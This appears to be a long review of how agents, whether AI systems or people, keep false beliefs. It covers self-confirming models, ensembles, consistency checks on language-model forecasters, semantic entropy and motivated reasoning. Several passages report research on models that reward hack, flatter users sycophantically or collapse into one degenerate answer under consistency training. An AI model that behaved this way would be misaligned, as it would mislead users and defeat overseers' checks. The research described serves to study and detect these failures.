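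The condition is necessary because the rival might be true, and evidence for a true rival would grow without limit if the agent's model kept making wrong predictions about the actions it was taking. The condition is also sufficient because no rival can consistently predict better than a model whose predictions are already right. The ratio of any rival's likelihood to that of the true distribution starts at 1 and does not tend to rise. By Ville's inequality, the ratio has at most a 1/α chance of ever exceeding α. If the agent began almost certain of the self-confirming belief, a threshold of 100 would give it at most about a 1 percent chance of ever switching.

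The model can persist against every rival only if its self-confirming beliefs have a total starting probability of at least 1/α. This minimum is one half when the threshold α is 2, but only 1 percent when α is 100. A stubborn agent can therefore become trapped even if it began with an open mind. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, a later version of Ba's work, adds that a simple false model with firmly held beliefs can be more robust than a complex correct one.

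An agent that considers many rival models and has a low threshold for switching can also get stuck with a false one. Suppose ten outcomes are equally likely, and each of ten rivals predicts a different one with near certainty. After a single outcome, one rival will fit about nine times as well as the true model. In Ba's version of this example, the agent switches to that rival and then takes an action for which all the models make the same prediction, so it never gets the evidence that would make it switch back. Ba shows that the main theorem still holds if the threshold is greater than the number of rivals.

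### Pessimism about the market and confidence in oneself

One of Ba's applications compares optimistic and pessimistic investors. Each chooses between a safe asset with a known return and several risky ones, whose returns depend on both the market and the individual asset. Suppose the safe asset returns 3 percent and the best risky one averages 6 percent. An extreme pessimist thinks that no risky asset can average more than 2 percent, so she buys only the safe one. It returns 3 percent, as she predicted, and she sees no evidence against her view of the risky assets.

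An extreme optimist thinks that even the worst risky asset must return 8 percent on average. He invests and earns less. The quality of the individual assets can't explain the shortfall, so a slightly less optimistic model fits better. Milder errors in either direction can persist, because the investor can explain unexpected returns by misjudging individual assets.

The project agent resembles the optimist, because its inflated estimate makes it fund projects and see them fail. It would have more trouble discovering that an estimate was too low. If certain projects succeeded 70 percent of the time but the agent believed 40 percent, it would decline them all. It would need about 25 trials to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the true rate. It would expect to lose 250 on those trials, though it would actually gain 500 on average.

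This might suggest that overconfidence is easier to correct than underconfidence, but Ba finds the opposite when people misjudge their own ability. In this application, a worker is certain of his own ability, learns about a teammate's from their joint output, and adjusts his effort. Suppose that output is his effort plus his ability, multiplied by the teammate's ability, and that effort costs him half its square. He can choose an effort of 1, 2 or 3. His ability is really 3 and his teammate's is 1.6, so his best effort is 2. Ignoring random variation, he would reason as follows:

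| Ability he believes he has | Effort | Output | Ability he infers for teammate | Best effort in his view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 8.0 | 1.14 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 6.4 | 1.07 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 8.0 | 2.67 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 9.6 | 2.40 | 2 |

The overconfident worker lowers his effort to 1 and stays there, because a teammate with an ability of 1.07 would explain the output exactly. The underconfident worker alternates between effort levels of 2 and 3. No single value for his teammate's ability explains both outputs, so a model with a more accurate view of his own ability fits better. In Ba's general result, any degree of overconfidence can persist. Mild underconfidence can also persist, but greater underconfidence can persist only within certain ranges.

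Independent feedback can break the pattern. In another of Ba's examples, a worker has ability 1 but thinks it is 2, and his teammate's true ability is 3. The worker gets regular reviews that depend only on his own ability, so his model can no longer persist against every rival. But if he considers only models in which he is at least as able as his teammate, he can't lower his opinion of himself without also lowering his opinion of the teammate, which would make the team's output harder to explain. His model then persists against similar models, even though it predicts both the reviews and the output wrongly. An agent may therefore fail to correct a false belief because it doesn't consider the right alternative.

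The advantage of overconfidence also depends on how confidence affects behavior. *Rationally Misplaced Confidence* (Lemoine, 2018) studies agents that learn about their own ability and try harder when they are more confident. If they believe effort reliably improves results, they unlearn overconfidence faster than underconfidence and end up underconfident on average, but if they believe effort makes their results depend more on chance, they end up overconfident.

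### Evidence the agent blames on something else

Ba's overconfident worker protects his opinion of himself by lowering his opinion of his teammate. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, show how this can lead an agent to learn its way into worse and worse decisions. In their main example, average output is

Q = a + φ − L(e − φ),

where a is the agent's ability, φ describes its surroundings, e is its action, and L is the loss from an action that doesn't suit the surroundings. The best action is e = φ. The agent is certain that its ability is higher than it is, and uses its results to learn about φ.

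Suppose that a and φ are both really 0, but the agent believes its ability is 1. For simplicity, let the loss be 0.8 per unit of mismatch. The agent starts with the correct belief about its surroundings and chooses e = 0. It expects an output of 1 but gets 0 on average. Since it doesn't doubt its ability, it concludes that φ is about −0.56, which would explain the result. If it could not change its action, its belief would stay there and do no further harm.

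But the agent then changes its action to −0.56 to suit the surroundings it believes in. It expects output to improve, but output falls to −0.44. It lowers its estimate of φ to −1.05, adjusts its action again, and then lowers the estimate to −1.49. This continues until it settles at −5, where it expects an output of −4 and gets −4. Its initial error of 1 now lowers its output by 4 in every period.

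The agent ends up further from the truth when choosing the right action matters more. With a loss of 0.4 per unit, its estimate of its surroundings would settle at about −1.7, but with a loss of 0.9 it would settle at −10. With a larger loss, each wrong adjustment reduces output more, and the agent has to think even worse of its surroundings to explain the reduction. Underconfidence does much less damage. If the agent believed its ability was −1, its estimate would settle at about 0.56 and it would lose only 0.44 per period, because the output lost to its first mistaken adjustment would make it partly reverse its conclusion.

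Heidhues and colleagues compare the process to a pattern that management researchers call the "set-up-to-fail syndrome". A manager is disappointed with an employee, so he supervises her more closely and gives her duller work. She loses motivation and performs worse, which seems to confirm his opinion.

Surprise is only a temporary warning here. Once the agent has settled on its explanation, it predicts its average output correctly, and Heidhues and colleagues show that its beliefs also pass a test comparing the pattern of its remaining errors with the true random variation. A calibration check on the actions it takes would find nothing wrong. But returning to e = 0 would reveal the problem, because the agent would expect an output of −8 and get 0.

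People who are free to choose don't necessarily find such an action. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* makes the theoretical prediction that overconfident people form increasingly mistaken beliefs about their circumstances, and *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* supports it. In the experiment, letting biased people try different actions and gather new information did not help, and sometimes made things worse.

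### Testing a model without a rival

In *Learning and Model Validation* (Cho and Kasa, 2015), an agent can reject its current model without first having a better one. It repeatedly updates the model's parameters and checks whether fitting the data requires larger or faster changes than the gradual drift it expects. It averages this signal over time so that one unusual event won't trigger a rejection. If the model fails the test, the agent picks another at random, favoring those that have forecast well.

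Their example is a central bank that believes it can lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. In fact only unexpected inflation has this effect, and the public learns what to expect. In the simulation, inflation gradually rises to about 5 percent, where the bank no longer makes systematic forecasting errors. An unusual run of shocks then weakens the bank's belief in the trade-off. The bank lowers inflation and finds that this does less harm than it expected, so it lowers inflation further. The rapid change makes the model fail the test, and the bank switches to a model with no trade-off, which keeps inflation near zero.

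A bank that instead averages the same two models, weighted by their probabilities, does worse. It eventually becomes confident in the false trade-off, because the model that includes this trade-off better tracks the effects of the bank's own policy. The usual guarantees about Bayesian learning don't apply, since both models are wrong about how the bank's beliefs affect the economy.

Cho and Kasa's test doesn't completely avoid self-confirmation. Each model can adapt to the data that its own use produces and pass the test, so rejections are rare and depend on unusual shocks. In another of their examples, the procedure leads the bank to the wrong model. Worrying that all one's models may be wrong has a similar weakness. In Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (2025), the agent worries less when a model explains past observations well, as a self-confirming model does.

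### Disagreement among learned models

Artificial agents often learn a model of their environment from data, and their designers can train an ensemble of several models instead of one. The models typically start from different random settings and may learn from different samples of the same data. They tend to agree where they have plenty of data and disagree where they have little. The agent can treat disagreement as a warning before it acts, whereas surprise comes only afterward.

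Suppose each model in an ensemble estimates a success rate from a random sample of the available records. If there are four records and the true rate is 0.30, the models' estimates will typically have a standard deviation of about 0.2. With 10,000 records, it will typically be less than 0.005. A cautious agent can subtract a multiple of this spread from its estimate to avoid plans that look good only because its models have little data on them. This can also stop a planner from exploiting errors that differ between models.

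Disagreement doesn't reveal an error that all the members share. For any set of predictions, the members' average squared error equals

(squared error of their average prediction) + (variance among their predictions).

An ensemble is better at detecting ignorance than corruption, because the agent can see only the second term without knowing the outcome. Suppose someone recorded two thirds of the project agent's failures as successes. With 100 records, the members' estimates would scatter around 0.76 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. Subtracting two standard deviations would give about 0.67, and the agent would still fund every project. With 10,000 records, the members would agree almost perfectly, and the adjusted estimate would be 0.75. Collecting more records of the same kind would therefore make the agent less cautious about the same error.

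Designers can also use disagreement to guide exploration by rewarding the agent for trying actions whose results its models predict differently. The new data help to settle the disagreement. Caution has the opposite effect, because an agent that always avoids uncertain options, like the pessimistic investor, never learns whether they are good. But even an agent rewarded for exploring disagreements has no special reason to test a prediction that all its models share. To find shared errors, it has to try some actions whose results it thinks it already knows.

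An agent can use surprise to detect an error that all members of its ensemble share, which disagreement between them does not reveal. If the old records were wrong but the agent counts new results correctly, every member will predict about 76 successes in the next hundred projects, but the agent will count only 30.

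## Checking beliefs against one another

Calibration and surprise both depend on outcomes, which may arrive late or never. An agent can look for errors sooner by comparing its answers to related questions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a forecaster that puts Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup at 50 percent. A team can't win without getting through the group stage, so the forecaster should give Argentina at least a 50 percent chance of getting through. If it gives 40 percent, at least one of the two answers is wrong, whatever the results of the tournament.

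A consistency check compares two or more answers that are related by logic or probability. A violation occurs when the answers conflict. It proves that at least one of them is wrong, but doesn't identify which.

### What a contradiction costs

Suppose the project agent gives a probability of 0.76 when asked whether a project will succeed but 0.70 when asked whether it will fail, perhaps because reward has affected only the first answer. The two credences add up to 1.46 instead of 1. The agent would therefore pay 76 for a ticket that returns 100 on success and 70 for a ticket that returns 100 on failure, spending 146 to receive 100 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

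The agent could also improve its accuracy without learning anything about the project. If it subtracts 0.23 from each credence, they add up to one, and its total squared error falls whether the project succeeds or fails:

| Credences in success and failure | Error if it succeeds | Error if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 and 0.70 | 0.548 | 0.668 |
| 0.53 and 0.47 | 0.442 | 0.562 |
| 0.76 and 0.24 | 0.115 | 1.155 |
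| 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.980 | 0.180 |

Bruno de Finetti studied the connection between coherence and accuracy for squared error. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007) extend the result to every continuous proper scoring rule. They prove that for any incoherent forecast, there is a coherent one with a lower total penalty in every possible outcome, and that no forecast has a lower total penalty than a coherent one in every outcome.

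Plotting each pair of credences as a point, with success on one axis and failure on the other, shows why the result holds. The two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts lie on the straight line between them. The nearest point on that line to (0.76, 0.70) is (0.53, 0.47). By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the original point to either outcome equals its squared distance from the line, 0.106, plus the squared distance from the nearest point to that outcome. Moving to the nearest point therefore reduces the squared distance to both outcomes by 0.106. With more events, the coherent forecasts fill a shape whose corners are possible outcomes, and moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest point of the shape still brings it closer to every corner. For other scoring rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a related measure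 called a Bregman divergence.

The improvement is real, but it doesn't return the agent to 0.30. The agent ends up at 0.53, above its break-even point of 0.50, so it still funds a losing project. It has also moved its credence in failure from 0.70, which was right, to 0.47. Once its credences are coherent, the theorem can't improve them further. The last two rows of the table are both coherent, and each does better than the other in one of the two outcomes. Seidenfeld (1985) makes a related point in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* about Dawid's observation that coherent forecasters are certain of being calibrated in the long run. Because every coherent forecaster has this certainty, it gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another.

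### A program that checks itself

Checking beliefs against one another has a counterpart in computer science. In 1993, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published a test that can find errors in a program by using only the program's own answers.

The program f takes a string of n bits and returns a single bit. Addition works position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0. The program is supposed to be linear, which means that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all strings x and y. The linear functions are the ones that add up a fixed selection of the bits, such as the first and the third. Each trial of the test has three steps:

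1. Pick two strings x and y at random.
2. Run the program on x, on y and on x + y.
3. Accept if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y).

O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, gives a short proof that if the program passes a trial with probability at least 1 − ε, some linear function agrees with it on at least a fraction 1 − ε of all inputs. For each linear function S, let c_S be the fraction of inputs on which the program agrees with S minus the fraction on which it disagrees. The squares of these numbers add up to 1, and the probability of passing is

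½ + ½ Σ c_S³.

The squares of the c_S sum to 1, so the sum of their cubes is at most the largest c_S. If the program passes with probability at least 1 − ε, the largest c_S must therefore be at least 1 − 2ε, so the program disagrees with the corresponding linear function on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

The test needs few trials. A program that differs from every linear function on more than 5 percent of inputs has less than a 5 percent chance of passing 60 trials in a row, even when there are too many possible strings to list.

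A program that is close to linear can also correct its own scattered errors. To find the right value for a string x, pick a random string y and compute

f(y) + f(x + y).

If both answers are right, y cancels out and the sum is the correct value for x. Each string is random on its own, so each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, and the sum is right with probability at least 1 − 2ε. If 5 percent of the program's answers are wrong, the sum is right at least 90 percent of the time, and a majority vote over five choices of y is right more than 99 percent of the time.

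But passing the test shows only that the program is close to *some* linear function. There are 2ⁿ of them, and O'Donnell points out that the test does not identify which one. Suppose the programmer wanted the sum of the first and second bits, but the program adds the first and third. It will pass every trial while giving the wrong answer on half of all inputs. Self-correction will not help, and if the program gives the intended answer on a few of those inputs, self-correction will replace those answers with wrong ones.

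For this reason, *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) treats the linearity test as a first step, before further tests of whether the function is one the designer wants. Any two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so correct answers from outside for just ten randomly chosen inputs would expose the wrong function with a probability of 99.9 percent.

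### Which distortions leave contradictions

The project agent's corrupted credences of 0.76 in success and 0.24 in failure are consistent, like the program that adds the wrong bits, and they remain consistent when the agent distinguishes early from late success. Suppose its evidence supports a 0.10 chance of early success, 0.20 of late success and 0.70 of failure, and it values both kinds of success equally. The tilting formula turns these into 0.25, 0.51 and 0.24. The first two still add up to 0.76, and all three add up to one. The formula always produces an ordinary probability distribution, so no question about these outcomes can reveal a contradiction.

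Contradictions appear if reward affects the agent's answer to each question separately. Suppose that whenever someone asks the agent about a good outcome, reward multiplies the odds of a "yes" by 7.4. The agent then gives a probability of 0.45 for early success and 0.65 for late success. These add up to 1.10, but the total can't exceed 1 because the two outcomes can't both happen.

The distortion may also vary with the wording of the question. The agent might give 0.76 to its own project and 0.30 to an identical project that belongs to someone else. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with its user, as this kind of inconsistency. Each answer may look reasonable by itself, and the problem becomes clear only when someone compares the answers the model gives to users with different opinions.

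The most useful check is to describe the same facts in different ways, varying whatever reward might depend on, such as who benefits, and see whether the belief changes. This can't detect a belief that is equally distorted under every description, and researchers have given language models false beliefs that survive a good deal of questioning.

### Contradictions in chess programs and forecasters

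Consistency checks are especially useful where nobody knows the right answers. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. It rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game when there are no pawns and castling is impossible. Yet across 200,000 such positions, these changes shifted the program's rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2 percent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent. In one position from a master-level game, the program put Black's chance of winning at 68 percent, then at zero after the move it had recommended.

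Giving the program eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also found up to nine times as many large failures by looking for them deliberately instead of picking positions at random. An agent that checks a random sample of its beliefs may therefore miss serious contradictions.

The researchers then asked two language models of the time, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, for forecasts that should be consistent with one another. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. GPT-4 strongly violated the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one in 10.9 percent of 175 pairs, and Bayes' rule, which links conditional probabilities, in 58.8 percent of 51 sets. Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong violations among paraphrased questions. In a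 separate test with 1,560 criminal records, GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail to 78 suspects but changed its decision when the researchers made their records worse.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure violations by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For an event with credence a and its opposite with credence b, the measure is

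V = −2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)],

which is zero when a and b add up to one. Paleka and colleagues count a violation when V reaches 0.01, which corresponds to credences of about 0.5 and 0.6. The project agent's 0.76 and 0.70 would score 0.24.

They applied ten such checks to forecasters built from eight language models, then compared the violations with the forecasters' squared error on questions whose answers were known by then. They used 242 questions from prediction markets and 1,000 that they generated from news articles. A correlation of 1 would mean that forecast error rises in exact proportion to violations:

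| Check | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrases | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Some checks therefore predict accuracy well and others hardly at all. Part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy arises because more capable models tend to be better at both. The forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with their forecasting error, at 0.55 for the market questions and 0.38 for the news questions. Comparing forecasters' consistency can help someone choose between them, but it doesn't show which of a forecaster's answers to doubt.

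Newer models make fewer simple mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two basic checks, such as whether a model rates a bitcoin price above $220,000 as no more likely than one above $200,000. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) uses a more comprehensive measure, based on the bets a set of forecasts would allow, and finds that coherence still varies considerably among recent models.

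### Asking the same question again

The simplest consistency check repeats a question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers from a language model and group those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. They then calculate

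−Σ P(c) ln P(c),

where P(c) is the probability that an answer falls in group c. If the model gives one answer seven times and another three times, its semantic entropy is about 0.61. If all ten answers agree, it is zero.

High semantic entropy is a sign that the model is making something up. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model may name the right mutation one time and a wrong one the next. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one about 79 percent of the time. The figure was 69 percent for entropy that treats different wordings as different answers, and 70 percent for asking the model whether its answer was true.

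Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy doesn't address errors that a model repeats consistently, including those it learned from false training data or from rewards for misleading people. A model that answers "yes, it will succeed" ten times out of ten has a semantic entropy of zero, whether its confidence comes from evidence or from reward. The method is good at detecting ignorance, but it detects corruption only when the corruption makes the model's answers vary in meaning.

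### Removing contradictions

An agent that finds a contradiction could adjust its answers until they agree. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini by asking it related questions and moving its forecasts to the nearest consistent values. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither their accuracy nor their consistency on other checks reliably improved. Fluri and colleagues found a similar pattern when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong violations of consistency between opposite questions fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but those between paraphrases rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent.

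Such disappointments are consistent with the domination theorem, which covers only the total error over a set of linked forecasts. When the project agent corrected its forecast of failure from 0.70 to 0.47, that forecast got worse, even though the total error fell. To do better, the agent has to work out which answer has the weaker support. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained a language model to reconcile forecasts by examining the reasoning behind each one. This reduced inconsistency by 82 to 90 percent and improved the squared-error score of a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 by 9.3 percent. Such a model might detect that the project agent's 0.70 is based on a record of past projects and its 0.76 on a hopeful story. If reward had led the agent to produce plausible reasons for both answers, examining them would help less.

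Training a model to forecast accurately can also make its answers more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a version of Qwen3-8B that was trained to forecast using real outcomes, with no reward for consistency. Its violations on Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks fell by 15 percent overall, although its answers about events and their opposites became less consistent.

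### When training rewards agreement

Developers sometimes reward agreement among a model's answers directly, because they can do so without knowing the correct ones. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model with seven billion parameters answer each mathematics problem 32 times, and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. When trained on two of the problem sets, the model's best results on new problems matched those of a model that learned from the correct answers. When trained on a third, harder set, it improved at first, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, because it had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. Stopping training at the peak avoids the collapse, but finding the peak requires a small set of problems with known answers.

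*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a smaller model that was asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water for a certain concentration. The model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to an unrelated question about a spinning wheel. Every sampled answer was 0, so the model received the maximum reward.

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyze an idealized version of this training. If the reward for answer i is the probability p_i that another sample agrees with it, then under one standard training rule p_i changes at the rate

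p_i(p_i − Σ p_j²).

Suppose a model, asked repeatedly whether a project will succeed, outputs "succeed" 76 percent of the time and "fail" 24 percent of the time. The squares of these frequencies sum to about 0.64. Because 0.76 is above that sum and 0.24 is below it, training makes "succeed" more common and "fail" less common until the model only outputs "succeed". The training amplifies whichever answer is more common at the start, so if the model had started with "succeed" 30 percent of the time, it would have ended up always outputting "fail". Hwang and Hwang show that encouraging the model to explore can keep the minority answer from disappearing, but if the encouragement treats all answers alike, it can't make a correct minority answer more common than a wrong majority answer.

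After such training, repeating the question no longer helps, because semantic entropy is zero for both right and wrong answers. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that agreement rose much faster in a model trained on its own majority answers than in one trained on correct answers, but the faster rise brought no matching gain in accuracy. Pres and colleagues, who favor training models for consistency, accept that a model could satisfy a consistency measure with useless answers. They recommend combining consistency training with other training goals or limiting how far the model can drift from its original behavior.

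Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested how consistency training affects faults a model already has. They gave open models one of four faults, applied seven kinds of this training, and compared the models before and after in 602 runs. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in how its work is scored, became less common in 63 percent of runs, but sycophancy did so in only 25 percent. One method, which trained models to have the same internal activity with and without a misleading cue in the question, reduced reward hacking by 55 percentage points on average but raised sycophancy by 19.

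Africa and Mani suggest that the difference comes from how stable each fault is. The sycophantic models confirmed users' wrong answers with much the same praise each time, whereas the reward-hacking models used many different tricks, so agreement reinforced the sycophancy and disrupted the reward hacking. Training the models on their own answers without choosing among them also reduced reward hacking but left sycophancy almost unchanged, so the choosing seems to contribute to the rise in sycophancy.

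The result also depends on the model's starting point. Sycophancy barely changed in a Llama model already tuned on human feedback, but rose by about 20 points in the version without that tuning. Earlier researchers had used the same kinds of training to make ordinary models less sycophantic. Those models usually answered honestly when the user expressed no opinion, so the training could extend their honest answers to cases where the user did express one.

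## Motivated reasoning in people

People are the best-studied learners whose wishes affect what they believe. An experimenter can give someone evidence, work out what it supports, and measure how far the person's beliefs depart from that when they prefer one conclusion. Like the project agent, people can reflect, search their memories and collect new observations, but they often keep beliefs that suit them.

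### How people reach the conclusions they want

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) argues that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade an impartial observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. The bias is in how they look for support. A student who hopes to do well may remember more of her successes than her failures, and come up with a theory about why her personality suits academic work. She feels objective because she doesn't realize that a different wish would have brought different memories to mind, and might even have let her justify the opposite conclusion.

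If Kunda is right, people won't discover much by going over their argument again, because each step may be sound and the problem is what they left out. But their wishes have a limited effect on what they believe. They often accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments are strong.

Wishes can also affect when someone stops looking for evidence. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited. Some believed a color change would mean they were healthy, and others believed it would mean they had the deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed color. People who hoped for a change waited longer before deciding the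 test was over and were more likely to test themselves again.

This habit alone could produce the project agent's error. Suppose the agent runs small trials that look favorable 30 percent of the time. It accepts a favorable result at once but repeats an unfavorable one, up to a total of four trials. The chance that it ends with a favorable result is

1 − 0.70⁴ = 0.76.

The agent reads every trial correctly. It would find the mistake only by counting the trials it had set aside.

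Kunda was answering critics who had argued in the 1970s that such results could be explained without motives. In their view, people might draw flattering conclusions because those conclusions seem more plausible given what they already believe. Much of the later research aims to determine whether motives are needed to explain the results.

### Good news and bad news

In a typical experiment, people take a test, estimate how they rank against others, receive imperfect information about their rank, and estimate it again. The experimenter knows how reliable the information is, so Bayes' rule gives the correct revision.

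Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave people good or bad news about their intelligence and beauty. People followed Bayes' rule fairly closely after good news. After bad news, they paid too little attention to how strong the evidence was, revised their estimates less predictably, and became reluctant to learn more. In a neutral control task, the direction of the news made no difference. Möbius and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Self-Confidence*, also found that people gave more weight to good feedback about their ability than to bad, and that they revised their beliefs too little overall. Both biases were much weaker in a control experiment that didn't involve self-image.

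In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Zimmermann (2019) asked how long the effects of feedback last. In his main experiment, 339 people, mostly students in Bonn, solved ten puzzles from an intelligence test. He put each person in a group of ten and asked them to estimate the probability that they ranked in the top half. Most then learned whether they had ranked above or below each of three randomly chosen members of their group. For someone who initially thinks every rank is equally likely, losing two of the three comparisons should lower this probability from 50 to 26 percent. Because the comparisons were random, people of equal ability received different feedback.

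Some people gave their second estimate the same day and others a month later. Another 115 people, in a later version, also waited a month, but Zimmermann told them in advance that they would have to estimate their rank again and that accuracy would affect their pay. The average changes, in percentage points, were:

| Time of second estimate | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | +10.8 | −14.2 |
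| A month later | +11.1 | −3.8 |
| A month later, with advance notice | +12.8 | −15.8 |

On the day they received feedback, people took bad news seriously, and Zimmermann found only weak signs of a bias toward good news. A month later, the effect of good news was intact, but almost three quarters of the effect of bad news had disappeared. Among people who received no feedback, the average estimate was practically the same after a month. A person who examined her reasoning just after the feedback might have found nothing wrong with it.

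Memory seems to explain much of the change. Zimmermann paid a separate group of 119 people to recall their feedback after a month. About 91 percent of those who had received good news recalled it correctly, compared with 50 percent of those who had received bad news. Those with bad news also tended to remember it as better than it was. Twenty minutes after receiving the feedback, all but one person had remembered it.

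People who received bad news probably still had it in memory. A quarter of them answered "I don't recall", although this answer paid nothing and a guess might have earned 2 euros. When Zimmermann asked 45 people a hard question about numbers they had seen on a list, with the same payment, only one answered "I don't recall". People with bad news also remembered fewer of the two parts of the session that concerned the intelligence test (0.8 on average, compared with 1.3), but remembered the unrelated parts about as well as everyone else. Zimmermann concludes that people suppress unwelcome feedback and whatever would remind them of it.

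John Conlon proposes a less deliberate process, in which rehearsing memories biases what people later recall and believe. Someone who enjoys thinking about her successes may rehearse them more often and so remember them more easily, without trying to forget anything.

Either process would mislead the project agent. If it remembered 91 percent of its successes and 50 percent of its failures, 30 successes in 100 projects would look like a success rate of 44 percent. That is still below its break-even point, so forgetting at this rate would not be enough to make it fund the projects, but it would reduce the additional bias needed to do so.

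### Unequal updating without a motive

A common experiment asks people how likely they are to experience an event such as card fraud, tells them how often it happens to people like them, and then asks again. Many studies report that people revise their estimates more when the news is good. Some researchers find no such bias, and others find unequal updating even when people have no reason to prefer one answer.

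This comparison can make a rational person look biased. Suppose someone puts the average person's risk at 40 percent and her own at 30 percent, because she is careful with her card. She then learns that the average risk is 35 percent. Since 35 is higher than her estimate for herself, the experimenter may classify this as bad news. But the average risk is lower than she thought, so she should lower her own estimate. If her carefulness still reduces the odds by the same proportion, her new estimate should be about 26 percent. She has followed Bayes' rule, yet she appears to have become more optimistic after bad news.

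Researchers can test for such problems by using events that nobody hopes for or fears. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) did this in *Optimism where there is none*, which reports three preregistered experiments with 300 people in total. They found apparently biased updating that no motive could explain, and their results varied with the sample and the method of analysis.

Garrett and Sharot (2023) disagree in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*. They tested 100 people on 39 events, such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks, and counted only the events each person rated as neutral. Participants revised their estimates equally in both directions. They also report that three of the four methods Burton and colleagues applied to their own data show no bias. They argue that Burton and colleagues introduced confounds by changing the original task, including the range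 of probabilities. Garrett and Sharot's study was not preregistered. Since the choice of analysis can decide the result, this kind of experiment is weak evidence for either side.

A deeper objection is that people with different beliefs should respond differently to the same news. Suppose a message about a project comes from one of two equally likely sources, one that is always right and one that is always wrong. If the project agent believes the chance of success is 76 percent, then by Bayes' rule it should give a message predicting success a 76 percent chance of being right, and a message predicting failure only a 24 percent chance. The agent would be reasoning correctly from an inflated starting belief, even though it would seem to trust news because it likes it.

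In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, Thaler (2020) designed an experiment that avoids this problem. He asked people questions such as what percentage of children with a certain leukemia survive for five years, and had them give a number that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then read a message that the answer was higher or lower than their number. The message came from either a source that was always right or one that was always wrong. Since they considered both messages equally likely from either source, the message gave them no evidence about which source had sent it. If they trusted one direction more than the other, their prior beliefs couldn't explain it.

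About 1,500 people rated nearly 5,700 messages. On average, they rated good news about the world 0.2 percentage points less likely to be true than bad news, a difference well within the range of chance. But they rated messages that favored their political party 5.3 points more likely to be true, and messages that they had done better than expected 8.5 points more likely. The design can therefore detect motivated reasoning, and the results show that people don't always engage in it when a belief is pleasant. Thaler suggests that the belief must also be useful to them, such as by supporting their self-image or helping them persuade others.

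Other studies partly support this explanation. *Belief updating* (Barron, 2021) found no bias toward good news when only money was at stake. *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information* (Drobner and Goerg, 2021) found that people were more optimistic about their relative performance when the task seemed more relevant to their self-image. People who had received more bad signals also protected their self-image by playing down the task's relevance. *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation* (Kozakiewicz, 2024) used a control condition designed to isolate the manipulation of beliefs, and found a strong difference between the effects of good and bad news. Alexander Coutts, however, found the same unequal updating whether the information was about people themselves, their money or something neutral, which suggests that motive was not the cause in his experiment.

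### Choosing one explanation

The size of the bias may depend on how a person handles competing explanations. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, had people guess whether a colored ball came from urn X or urn Y. The ball could have come from either of two carts, whose urns held different mixtures of colors, so the same ball could be evidence for X on one cart and for Y on the other. In some rounds, people earned more if the urn was X, whatever they guessed.

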